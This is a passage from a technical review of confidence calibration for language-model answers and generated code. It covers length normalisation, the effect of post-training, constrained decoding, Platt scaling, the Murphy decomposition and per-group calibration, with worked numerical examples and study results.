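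The usual remedy is the geometric mean of the N token probabilities, a step called length normalisation:

score = exp((1/N) × Σ log P(token))

The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.95 for both answers. *LITCAB* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) uses this mean for answers of a phrase or a sentence. But it can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a model answers a question about a person with a 20-token sentence in which the name has a probability of 0.30 and the other 19 tokens have 0.99 each. The geometric mean is 0.93, but it would have been 0.30 if the model had written only the name.

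A text of several paragraphs may contain both right and wrong statements, so a single score for the whole text makes little sense. For biographies, Liu and colleagues had one model extract the separate claims, then matched each claim to its passage in the text. They took the geometric mean of the word probabilities in that passage and had another model check the claim against Wikipedia.

A normalised score is also no longer the probability that the model produces the response. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (February 2026) notes this and recommends raw probabilities for short answers and normalised ones for long answers, where the raw numbers become tiny.

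Normalisation also fails to remove the dependence on length. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) ran the language model Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summarisation and school mathematics, with 2,000 items from each data set. Longer outputs had lower sequence probabilities. Averaging over tokens reversed the trend, so longer outputs looked more certain. The quality of the translations hardly changed with length, so both trends were misleading on that task. To correct the scores, the researchers fit a straight line that predicts uncertainty from length and subtract its prediction from each score. For summaries and mathematics, where quality does change with length, they add back a second line fitted to the quality of the outputs.

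In mathematics, a longer solution can be a sign of error. *TokUR* (2025) tried to detect wrong solutions on three sets of mathematics problems and found that length normalisation lowered the AUROC of two token-based scores. A score based only on length, with shorter solutions counted as more confident, was competitive on all three sets. Deciding whether to normalise therefore requires labelled answers from the task at hand.

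### Several wordings of one answer

A model can answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose it gives these wordings probabilities of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.20, and other sentences that name Paris another 0.10. The model names Paris 90% of the time, but its most likely wording has a probability of 0.35. A fitted curve could correct this if the probability of every answer were split among its wordings in the same way. But a year usually has one natural wording and an explanation has hundreds, so the same 0.35 can stand for very different degrees of certainty.

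*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how a model can choose the wrong option in a multiple-choice test because different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. If the right option is "computer" but the model is more likely to write "PC", the probability of "PC" doesn't count towards the right option, and a wrong option with a single common wording can overtake it. The paper proposes adjusting each option's probability for how likely that option is in the context of the task without the particular question. This can improve the choice, but the adjusted score is no longer a probability.

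*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition from other wordings of the answers cannot change the top choice if the probability on strings outside the list of options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. With 0.50 on the first option, 0.25 on the second and 0.20 outside the list, the second could reach at most 0.45. The confidence is still uncertain, because the first option's full probability could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.70.

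Sampling avoids the problem. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the responses as the confidence. This requires 50 generations per question instead of one.

### Predicting text and predicting truth

Pre-training, the first and longest phase of a language model's training, minimises log loss on the next token of existing text, so the model has to match the frequencies of words in that text. If 70% of the passages on some subject repeat a popular error, a model with the lowest possible loss gives the error a probability of 0.7. Kalai and colleagues argue that even with accurate sources, a model will produce false statements wherever it cannot tell them apart from facts, as with an obscure date that follows from no pattern.

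It may therefore seem surprising that models fresh from pre-training, called base models, are often well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose that on all questions where a base model gives 70% of its probability to one meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The part of the log loss that depends on this split is then

−0.6 × log(0.7) − 0.4 × log(0.3) = 0.696

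Lowering the probabilities of all wordings of that answer so that they sum to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training should make such an easy improvement, and once no improvements of this kind remain, the model is calibrated over meanings.

To lower the probability of the right wordings from the first token on, the network must represent, before it has written anything, how likely it is to end up with each answer. This is plausible when the question asks for a capital city, but not when it requires a long calculation. The researchers proved that calibration is equivalent to having no such improvement left. They conjecture that pre-training finds these improvements, and have partial proofs.

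They tested it in more than 650 evaluations, on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models that answered at once, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics, and small models did about as well as large ones. These questions have accepted answers, and common text is mostly correct about them, so the result is weaker evidence about subjects where popular errors are frequent.

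### Training after pre-training

Companies turn a base model into an assistant with further training, called post-training. OpenAI published a before-and-after comparison for GPT-4 in 2023, using part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. The ECE of the probabilities for the options A to D was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training.

Newer open models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six models on MMLU in three conditions: the base model, the post-trained model with a plain prompt, and the post-trained model in its usual chat format. The table gives the ECE over all four options, with ten equal-width bins.

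| | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

The average rises from 0.06 to 0.22, and most of the increase comes from post-training rather than the chat format. Accuracy rose in every case, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement. The chat format has another effect. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models whether a given answer was true, the probability of "true" averaged about 16 points higher if the answer appeared in the model's own turn than if it appeared in the user's.

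Training for reward probably causes much of the damage to calibration. Suppose that, for some kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B is right the other 40%, and a right answer earns one point. A model that writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average. A model that always writes A earns 0.6. Training for reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, while training with log loss would keep it at 0.6.

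Post-training that keeps using log loss should harm calibration less, and experiments support this. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base Mistral-7B model and a version trained to imitate example replies, also with log loss, were better calibrated than a version trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), imitation training lowered the average ECE of a Qwen3 model to 0.034, even though the model had already gone through reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning instead left it at 0.135, slightly below its starting value, and only because the model had become more accurate. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers made models more overconfident on mathematics, where their ECE was already above 0.3.

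Platt scaling can correct this kind of overconfidence as long as answers with higher scores are still right more often. But the slope and intercept are fitted to one version of a model and one prompt format, so a developer who changes either should fit them again.

### Constraints on the output, and reasoning before it

Programs that use language models often force the output into a fixed format, such as JSON or a list of permitted labels. At each step, constrained decoding removes the tokens that don't fit the format and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.03 and "no" 0.01 because it is more likely to begin with a full sentence, restricting it to those two words changes the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. These are the probabilities given that the reply starts with one of the two words.

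With labels of several tokens, the constraint can even reverse the order. Take a list that permits only "New Delhi" and "Los Angeles", and a model that would like to answer "New York":

| | First word | Second word | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Los Angeles | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

After "New", only "Delhi" is allowed, so its probability rises from 0.1 to 1. Los Angeles is six times as likely as New Delhi without the constraint, but less likely with it. *AdapTrack* (2025) gives the general formula, in which the ratio between the probabilities of two valid outputs changes by the ratio of the probability the model left on permitted tokens over each output's steps. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) adds that most steps in a short JSON answer are only formatting, often with a single permitted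 token. That token has a probability of 1 under the constraint, so averaging over the whole output pulls the score towards 1. For example, the geometric mean of the probabilities of nine forced tokens and one answer token at 0.5 is 0.93.

It is less clear whether constraints make the answers themselves better or worse. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) finds that constraining only the final answer generally improves performance when the prompt and the preceding reasoning stay the same. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026), constrained JSON was on average less accurate than the best unconstrained method, but some of the best combinations of model and method used it. Either way, a developer who wants a confidence score can compute the token probabilities in a second pass without the constraint.

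Reasoning causes a similar problem. Many current models write out their reasoning before the answer, and the probability of the answer then depends on that reasoning. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to A in 60% of attempts and to B in 40%, and each time the model writes the answer it has reached with a probability of 0.99. The answer token has this probability even when the answer is wrong, because the 0.99 does not include the uncertainty about which reasoning the model would write. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which is the chance that the model will solve the problem, from confidence after reasoning, which is the chance that this particular answer is right.

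*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that, in models that read images as well as text, reasoning worsened the calibration of the sequence probability in most settings. For InternVL3-9B on a set of visual mathematics problems, the ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. Reasoning improved the calibration of agreement between repeated samples in all 16 comparisons. Sequence probability had the lowest ECE in 13 of 16 settings without reasoning, while agreement had the lowest in 13 of 16 settings with reasoning.

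Agreement among a model's answers can also understate its chance of being right. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident on school mathematics when they reasoned before answering. The most frequent answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the others.

### Eight scores for one set of answers

In November 2026, Luiz Alves and Aaron Vermeersch compared eight confidence scores in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. They asked which score would let a company automate the most if the model acted on its answers only when the confidence was above a threshold and a person handled the rest. They used gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, to answer 10,705 test questions. Nearly all the questions came from SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage. An automatic grader marked 81% of the model's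 answers as correct.

The model wrote each answer in JSON, with one field for the short answer and another for a sentence of explanation. The token-probability score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the short answer, computed without the format constraint. Its AUROC was 0.80. Taking the mean over the whole output lowered the AUROC to 0.64, because four fifths of the tokens were JSON syntax and explanation, whose probabilities have little to do with whether the answer is right. Fitting a rising curve to the scores afterwards could not have recovered the difference, because it leaves AUROC unchanged.

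Four of the other scores came from classifiers that Alves and Vermeersch trained on about 75,000 graded answers. One, which they call a confidence score head, is a logistic regression on the 2,304 numbers that make up the model's internal state at the last token. The other three use only the text of the passage, question and answer, so they also work with closed models. The remaining scores needed no training on these data. Laya is a separate model built to output probabilities for yes-or-no decisions. The judge is gemma-2-2b-it again, grading the answer in a second call. The stated score is a probability that the model writes next to its answer.

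The researchers then applied Platt scaling to the log-odds of each score. The last column shows the coverage when 95% of the accepted answers must be right.

| Score | AUROC | ECE before | ECE after | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score head | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.006 | 62.1% |
| Text classifier, random forest | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 22.7% |
| Text classifier, boosted trees | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.008 | 17.8% |
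| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 15.4% |
| Text classifier, linear | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 9.0% |
| Judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| Stated score | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.009 | 0.0% |

Before the correction, the three scores with the lowest ECE also had the lowest coverage. After it, every score had an ECE of 0.020 or less, but coverage still ranged from 0% to 62.1%.

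The head's large initial error came partly from how the training data was weighted. Right answers outnumbered wrong ones by three to one, so the researchers gave each right answer a third of the weight to balance them. This divides the odds of being right by three, so an answer with a true probability of 0.80 gets a score of 0.57. On the log-odds scale, that is a constant shift of −1.10, which an intercept can correct. Temperature scaling cannot correct it, because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, and here 0.5 should become 0.75. The head was also underconfident because the test questions accepted more alternative answers than the training questions did.

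### The Murphy decomposition

A formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973 explains why nearly equal ECEs can go with such different coverage. It splits the Brier score into three parts. Take a bin b in which all answers have confidence c_b and a share a_b of them is right. The average Brier score in that bin is (c_b − a_b)² + a_b(1 − a_b). Averaged over all bins, this becomes

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

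reliability = Σ (n_b / N) × (c_b − a_b)²

resolution = Σ (n_b / N) × (a_b − ȳ)²

uncertainty = ȳ × (1 − ȳ)

where ȳ is the base rate. Reliability is the calibration error, so in spite of its name a low value is good. It measures the same gaps as the ECE but squares them. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of the bins spreads around the base rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. If the confidences within a bin differ, the formula is an approximation.

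Suppose a model gives four answers a confidence of 0.30, of which two are right, and six answers 0.80, of which four are right. The base rate is 0.6, and the parts are

reliability = 0.4 × 0.20² + 0.6 × 0.133² = 0.027

resolution = 0.4 × 0.10² + 0.6 × 0.067² = 0.007

uncertainty = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240

The Brier score is 0.027 − 0.007 + 0.240 = 0.260. A perfect recalibration would change the two confidences to 0.50 and 0.67, which would reduce the reliability term to zero and the Brier score to 0.233. Resolution would remain 0.007 because the same answers would stay in the same two groups.

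Platt scaling did the same to the eight scores. It reduced the head's reliability term from 0.07 to 0.0001, and brought the others close to zero as well. What remains of each Brier score is then uncertainty minus resolution. With 81% of the answers right, uncertainty is 0.154, and subtracting the resolution that Alves and Vermeersch measured before the correction predicts the Brier scores they found after it:

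| Score | Resolution | 0.154 − resolution | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score head | 0.064 | 0.090 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Token probability | 0.051 | 0.103 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Laya | 0.029 | 0.125 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Judge | 0.029 | 0.125 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Stated score | 0.012 | 0.142 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Before the correction, the head's Brier score was no better than that of a constant forecast at the base rate, because its calibration error cancelled out its resolution. The stated score did almost the same as the constant forecast because its calibration error and resolution were both close to zero. It took only eight values, and nearly all answers shared one of them. Platt scaling can move that value to about 0.8, which is correct on average but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to accept.

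Laya and the judge have the same resolution, but at a target of 90% accuracy, Laya's coverage (the share of answers that could be accepted) was 57.3% and the judge's was 0.5%. Resolution adds up differences over the whole scale, while coverage at a strict target depends on the answers with the highest scores. Laya's highest-scoring answers contained few enough errors to stay above 90% accuracy, but too many to stay above 95%. AUROC also summarizes the whole scale, which is why four scores with an AUROC of 0.80 had coverages between 9.0% and 22.7%.

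Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, had seen a similar gap in an older system that searched Wikipedia and marked the answer in a passage. Temperature scaling cut its ECE from 0.271 to 0.040 on questions from Google searches. They also computed a measure that gives equal weight to the average error on right answers and the average error on wrong answers, and it fell only from 0.436 to 0.425. This means the average confidence of right answers was 13 points above that of wrong ones before the correction and 15 points above it afterwards. Their measure uses absolute errors, so it rewards exaggerated confidence and is a poor replacement for the Brier score, but it shows how little the separation improved.

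*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) applied Platt scaling to the confidence that GPT-5-mini stated when it judged how funny edited news headlines were. The ECE fell from 0.329 to 0.031, and the Brier score from 0.337 to 0.235. The uncertainty term of the Brier score cannot exceed 0.25, so with almost no calibration error left, the resolution is at most about 0.015.

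### How far the comparison carries

Alves and Vermeersch tested only one model, which had about two billion parameters and was compressed to save memory. This puts the judge and the stated score at a disadvantage, because both depend on how well this small model can evaluate its own answers. SQuAD supplied 98.5% of the test questions, and the other 164 came from TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions. On the TruthfulQA questions, the judge had an AUROC of 0.66 and the head 0.62, with wide and overlapping margins of error.

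The test of the Platt curves was also easy. The researchers split the test answers into ten parts, fitted each curve on nine and applied it to the tenth. All the answers came from the same source, so an ECE of 0.006 is what a company could hope for if its questions never changed. Both authors work for Egen AI, a consultancy that sells AI services and paid for the study, and their code is not public.

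They did test the scores on six other sets of questions, including biomedical texts, film plots and school textbooks. The model got 65% of these right, down from 81%. The head still ranked answers best, with an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.73 for token probability. But at a threshold of 0.5, the accuracy of the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. When the researchers chose a new threshold using the new answers, which is the most favourable case, the head's coverage at 95% accuracy was 20.7%, a third of what it had been, and no other score's coverage exceeded 0.4%.

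A lower base rate of right answers would by itself make a fitted curve miscalibrated. If the base rate dropped from 81% to 65% while the scores of right answers and of wrong answers each kept the same distribution, every log-odds would need to fall by 0.83, and a probability of 0.90 should become 0.80. A new intercept would correct this, but finding it takes some labelled answers from the new source.

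### Models that can only be reached from outside

Many companies use models whose internal states they cannot read, so they cannot use the confidence score head. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) studied this case in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, using three sizes of GPT-4.1 and four sets of questions. They started from the probability that the model gives when asked whether its answer is right, and compared a temperature-scaled version of it with a classifier trained on graded answers. For each question, the classifier used how well 20 extra sampled responses agreed and whether the model had been right on the 20 most similar questions in a reference set.

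The results for the largest model were:

| | AUROC, stated | AUROC, classifier | ECE, stated | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSense QA | 0.743 | 0.770 | 0.069 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.774 | 0.322 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| SciQ | 0.895 | 0.911 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.782 | 0.325 | 0.183 | 0.040 |

On three of the four sets, temperature scaling, which fits a single number, calibrated the stated confidence at least as well as the classifier did. The classifier was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which agrees with what Alves and Vermeersch found for their trained scores. The exception was SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard factual questions, where temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.183, possibly because it has no intercept.

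Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.57 with gemma-2-2b-it in the first study, and between 0.63 and 0.90 across the three GPT-4.1 models in the second. The questions and prompts also differed, but the comparison suggests that stated confidence did poorly in the first study in large part because the model was small.

The classifier's gain in ranking also depended heavily on the extra responses. With only the stated confidence and the similar questions, its AUROC for the largest model on SimpleQA was 0.667 instead of 0.782. Mbacke and colleagues describe the classifier's overhead as negligible, which is true if a company already samples 21 responses to every question. For a company that samples one, most of the improvement on SimpleQA would require sampling 20 more per question.

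## Generated code: one correction curve or several

Generated code is easier to grade than an answer to an open question, because a computer can run the code against tests and record a pass or a fail. For an open question, a grader has to decide whether the answer means the same as the reference answer. Test results provide the labels needed to fit Platt scaling, in large numbers and without human graders. But generated code ranges from a single missing line to a security patch, and one slope and one intercept may not suit every kind.

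### From a program to a chance of passing

A program can have hundreds of tokens, and Platt's curve takes one number. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, use the mean logit. For each token that the model wrote, they take the logit, the raw number behind its probability, and average over the n tokens of the program:

score = (1/n) × Σ logit(written token)

P(pass) = sigmoid(a × score + b)

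They label each program 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, fit a and b by minimising log loss on half of the problems, and test the fitted curve on the other half. With invented values of a = 0.5 and b = −10, a program with a mean logit of 18 gets a probability of 0.27, and one with a mean logit of 22 gets 0.73.

A token's raw logit does not account for the logits of other tokens. If only one other token has a non-negligible logit, a token with a logit of 20 has a probability of 0.62 when the other's logit is 19.5 and almost 1 when it is 10, yet it adds the same amount to the score in both cases. Hao and colleagues do not compare the mean logit with the mean token probability, which does account for other tokens.

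They used the corrected confidences to decide when to keep an answer from a small model, Llama 8B, and when to call a larger one, Llama 70B. Two of their five language benchmarks were for code. MBPP is a set of basic Python problems, and BigCodeBench has more complex instructions. They sorted the calibration problems into equal-count bins by the small model's confidence and computed how far the large model's average confidence exceeded the small model's in each bin. A new problem goes to the small model first. If its confidence falls in a bin where this gap is small, its answer is kept. Otherwise the large model answers.

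Correcting the confidences improved this routing on all five benchmarks. A rising curve never changes the order of one model's answers, but the routing compares two models, each with its own curve. The correction therefore changes the advantage in each bin, which determines the bins that go to the large model.

The measure is how much of the accuracy gap between the two models the combination closes, averaged over every possible share of calls to the large model. Random routing gets 0.5. On MBPP, Platt scaling got 0.690 and temperature scaling 0.677. Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy in its bin, got 0.661. A router from earlier work, which learns from examples which model to call, got at most 0.591 on MBPP and at most 0.432 on BigCodeBench, where it was below random routing.

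Good routing does not prove that the probabilities are well calibrated. Hao and colleagues report ECE only for image classification and MMLU. On MMLU, the correction lowered Llama 8B's ECE from 0.183 to 0.090.

### One curve per task

*Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) measured calibration on code directly. It tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, all now long out of date, on writing short functions, filling in a line in real Python projects, and repairing one-line bugs. For most tasks, code counted as correct if it passed all the tests. The raw scores were poor guides to correctness. Among line completions with a mean token probability above 0.9, only 52% passed.

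They fitted a separate Platt curve for each combination of model, score and dataset, testing on each fifth of the data in turn after fitting on the other four. The table gives some of the results for GPT-3.5. The skill score is the proportional reduction in Brier score compared with always predicting the base rate, so 0 means no improvement and a negative value means the base rate does better.

| Task | Score | ECE before | Skill before | ECE after | Skill after |
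|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line completion | Mean token probability | 0.46 | −0.87 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Line completion | Stated confidence | 0.42 | −0.92 | not given | 0.00 |
| Functions (HumanEval) | Product of token probabilities | 0.63 | −1.70 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Functions (HumanEval) | Mean token probability | 0.23 | −0.18 | not given | −0.02 |
| Bug repair (Defects4J) | Mean token probability | 0.73 | −3.39 | not given | −0.03 |

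Over all models, scores and tasks, Platt scaling cut the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03. Much of that improvement comes from scores that have little to do with correctness. For such a score, the best-fitting curve is almost flat and gives every answer a probability close to the base rate. All the answers then land in one bin and the ECE is near zero, as with the model that answered "cat" every time. Spiess and colleagues call this bucket collapse, and they leave out the ECE wherever the skill score is below 0.05. For GPT-3.5, only eight of the 30 combinations of score and dataset have a reported ECE after scaling. On bug repair, no score from any model had a skill score above 0.05.

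On HumanEval, the product of the token probabilities did better than their mean because it ranked the functions better, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.61. The product's dependence on length may have helped on this task, since length alone had an AUROC of 0.64.

The fitted curves did not transfer well to other kinds of code. Swapping curves between the two sets of short functions made little difference, and the average skill for one of GPT-3.5's scores fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. But when Spiess and colleagues fitted a curve to line completions and applied it to functions, the skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28 and the ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.54. A curve fitted to one task can be badly wrong for the other because GPT-3.5 got 33% of the line completions right but 65 to 72% of the functions, and because functions are longer, which shrinks the product of their token probabilities.

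### Errors that cancel out

Mixing the two kinds of code in one calibration set does not solve the problem, and it can make it harder to see. Suppose that a company fits one curve to 200 programs, half of them easy scripts and half of them difficult system code, and that the score is either −1 or 1:

| | Score −1 | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy scripts | 30 of 50 pass (60%) | 45 of 50 pass (90%) |
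| System code | 10 of 50 pass (20%) | 25 of 50 pass (50%) |
| Both together | 40 of 100 pass (40%) | 70 of 100 pass (70%) |
| Pooled curve | 0.40 | 0.70 |

With plain targets of 1 and 0, the pooled curve has a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of 0.22. Its ECE on the 200 programs is exactly 0, but every probability is 20 points too low for the scripts and 20 points too high for the system code. If the company accepts programs above 0.65, half of the system code it accepts will fail, and it will send back scripts that pass 60% of the time.

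Fitting separate curves to scripts and system code removes the 20-point error. The curve for scripts has a slope of 0.90 and an intercept of 1.30, and the curve for system code has a slope of 0.69 and an intercept of −0.69. The Brier score falls from 0.225 to 0.185, a drop equal to the square of the error (0.20² = 0.04). AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.78 because the two curves place low-scoring scripts, corrected to 0.60, above high-scoring system code, corrected to 0.50. A single rising curve can't raise AUROC because it keeps the scores in the same order.

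*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) describes the same danger for questions, where a model can be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals but still be calibrated on average. Multicalibration is the stricter requirement that a model be calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap.

In *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025) applied this to three open models, grouping the programs by language, length and complexity. For Qwen3 Coder on McEval, a benchmark with 40 programming languages, they measured the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each group. With one Platt curve for all programs, this was 0.051 for Python and 0.250 for Rust, which correspond to typical gaps of about 23 and 50 percentage points. Their best method reduced these figures to 0.027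 and 0.036. It fits a slope and an intercept to the group and confidence range with the largest error, and repeats this until the Brier score on separate data stops improving. The skill score over all languages rose from 0.160 with one Platt curve to 0.317 with this method. The figures for single languages are rough, because McEval averages only about 43 problems per language, and some of those were used for fitting.

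Most of this gain did not require separate slopes. Adding a fixed offset per group to the raw probability gave a skill of 0.297. The logistic version of this offset gave only 0.038, so the form of the correction matters too. When Campos and colleagues grouped by one attribute at a time, grouping by programming language helped most and grouping by complexity helped least.

### Local curves for code revisions

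Campos and colleagues chose their groups in advance, whereas Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an algorithm find them in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*. (This is a different Lin from the two who repaired Platt's algorithm.) The team tested 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on three tasks: repairing bugs (777 test examples), closing security holes (1,041), and changing code in response to a human reviewer's comment, which they call code refinement (900). The first two tasks used JavaScript and TypeScript, and the third covered nine languages. Each task had 1,615 to 1,917 separate examples for fitting the curves.

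#### The lowest token probability

The mean token probability can hide the one low-probability token that matters, and this is normal in a revision because most tokens only copy the existing code. If a revision has 50 tokens at 0.99, its mean and lowest token probabilities are both 0.99. If one of those tokens is at 0.20 instead, the mean falls only to 0.974, while the lowest falls to 0.20.

If 60% of revisions like the first are right and 20% of those like the second are, a curve fitted to the mean needs a slope of about 113, while one fitted to the minimum needs a slope of 2.3. Lin and colleagues used a standard penalty on large slopes, and with averaged scores the slope often stayed so small that every revision got nearly the same probability. On bug repair, the probabilities fitted from the mean token probability all fell into a single bin for five of the 14 models. This happened for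 none of the models when the minimum was used.

This happens partly because the raw probability is used as the score. Converting the two means to log-odds first would reduce the required slope from 113 to 1.9. On code refinement, the averaged scores ranked the revisions better than the minimum did, but they still collapsed for many models. The advantage of the minimum might therefore be smaller with a different fit.

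#### Clustering and fitting

To find similar examples, Lin and colleagues gave the original code, the instruction and the model's revision to an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. They compressed each list to 20 numbers and added the uncorrected confidence as a 21st. They then grouped the lists with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups of points, determines the number of clusters automatically and leaves isolated points out as outliers.

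Each cluster k gets its own curve, sigmoid(a_k × score + b_k). A new revision uses the curve of its nearest neighbour's cluster. If it is an outlier, it gets either the global curve or no correction. Most models needed only a few clusters, typically seven for bug repair, four for security and five for refinement.

The next table compares the two approaches, using the lowest token probability as the score. Here a revision counts as right if it brings the code closer to the reference solution. The figures are averages over the 14 models, calculated from the published results.

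| Task | ECE, one curve | ECE, local curves | Brier, one curve | Brier, local curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.206 | 0.204 |
| Security repair | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| Code refinement | 0.185 | 0.104 | 0.230 | 0.211 |

For the first two tasks, one curve was almost as good as several local curves. Both tasks start from the fixed rules of a code-checking tool, so their examples resemble each other. Local curves made a large difference only on refinement, where reviewers can ask for anything. Even there, the gain depends on how correctness is defined. When only an exact match with the reference counts as right, the average ECE falls from 0.154 to 0.115, but the Brier score barely changes, from 0.195 to 0.193.

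The comparison also gives the local curves an advantage. They have 60 possible combinations of settings for cluster size, density and the treatment of outliers. Lin and colleagues report the combination with the best calibration results, apparently on the test examples, whereas the single curve had no such settings to choose. In a follow-up on refinement, labels for 20 to 40% of the test set (180 to 360 examples) were enough to find settings about as good, and a company would need those labels as well.

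Some of the error on refinement probably came from differences between the fitting and test data rather than between clusters. CodeLlama-70B's revisions matched the reference exactly 51.8% of the time, but after the global correction, no threshold above 0.24 was useful for its averaged scores. This would happen if exact matches were much rarer in the fitting data, which came from a noisier collection. When the lowest token probability was used as the score, a single temperature gave this model an ECE of 0.09 on exact matches, compared with 0.21 for one Platt curve and 0.10 for the local curves. For Qwen2.5-72B, the single temperature also had the lowest ECE, but its Brier score was worse than that of the single Platt curve or the local curves.

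### Fewer labels per curve

Every extra curve has to make do with fewer labels. If n labelled programs have about the same score and a share p of them pass, the standard error of the fitted log-odds is roughly

1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

The table expresses this as the range that would contain about 95% of fitted probabilities. The middle row uses the cluster size that results from splitting 1,917 examples equally into five clusters, and 50 is the smallest cluster size that Lin and colleagues tried.

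| Labels | True probability 0.50 | True probability 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,917 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.09 to 0.11 |
| 380 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.04 to 0.22 |

This is the noise from the intercept alone. Uncertainty in the slope adds more at very high and very low scores. In the example of scripts and system code, the pooled curve was wrong by 20 points, so separate curves would improve calibration even with 50 labels each. If the two kinds of code differed from the pooled curve by only 5 points, separate curves fitted to 50 labels each would make calibration worse.

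Spiess and colleagues found that it can take more than 64 labels before a Platt curve has any skill, and that results keep improving into the hundreds. One of the grouped methods that Campos and colleagues tried corrects small bins within groups without a check on separate data, and it did worse than a single Platt curve in seven of eight comparisons. *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* uses more than 24 million interactions from programmers' editors, labeled by whether the developer accepted the suggestion. A general Platt curve brought no consistent benefit, but curves for individual users could help when a user had supplied enough data.

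### A pass is an imperfect label

More labels do not help if the labels are systematically wrong, as they are when tests miss bugs. If all correct programs pass and a share m of the faulty ones also pass, the share that passes among programs with a true chance p of being correct is p + m × (1 − p). With m = 0.25, a curve that predicts passes perfectly gives 0.70 where 60% of the programs are correct and 0.40 where 20% are. The overestimate is largest for the programs least likely to be correct, which are the ones that most need a review.

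Tests can also fail correct code. In the line completions that Spiess and colleagues studied, 6.89% of GPT-3.5's exact copies of the original line failed, because some tests depended on the network or on the order in which they ran. Comparing the text instead is too strict, since about half of the completions that passed differed from the original. The definition of correctness also changes the apparent quality of the confidence score. When that score was the product of token probabilities, its skill after Platt scaling was 0.07 for passing the tests and 0.38 for an exact match, perhaps because token probabilities are predictions about text.

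In the revision study, Qwen2.5-72B's security repairs matched the reference in 3.7% of cases, brought the code closer to it in 16.0%, and passed the code-checking tool in 70.2%. A correction curve fitted to one of these labels would be badly miscalibrated for the others.

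## Small models that state their confidence: why the intercept matters

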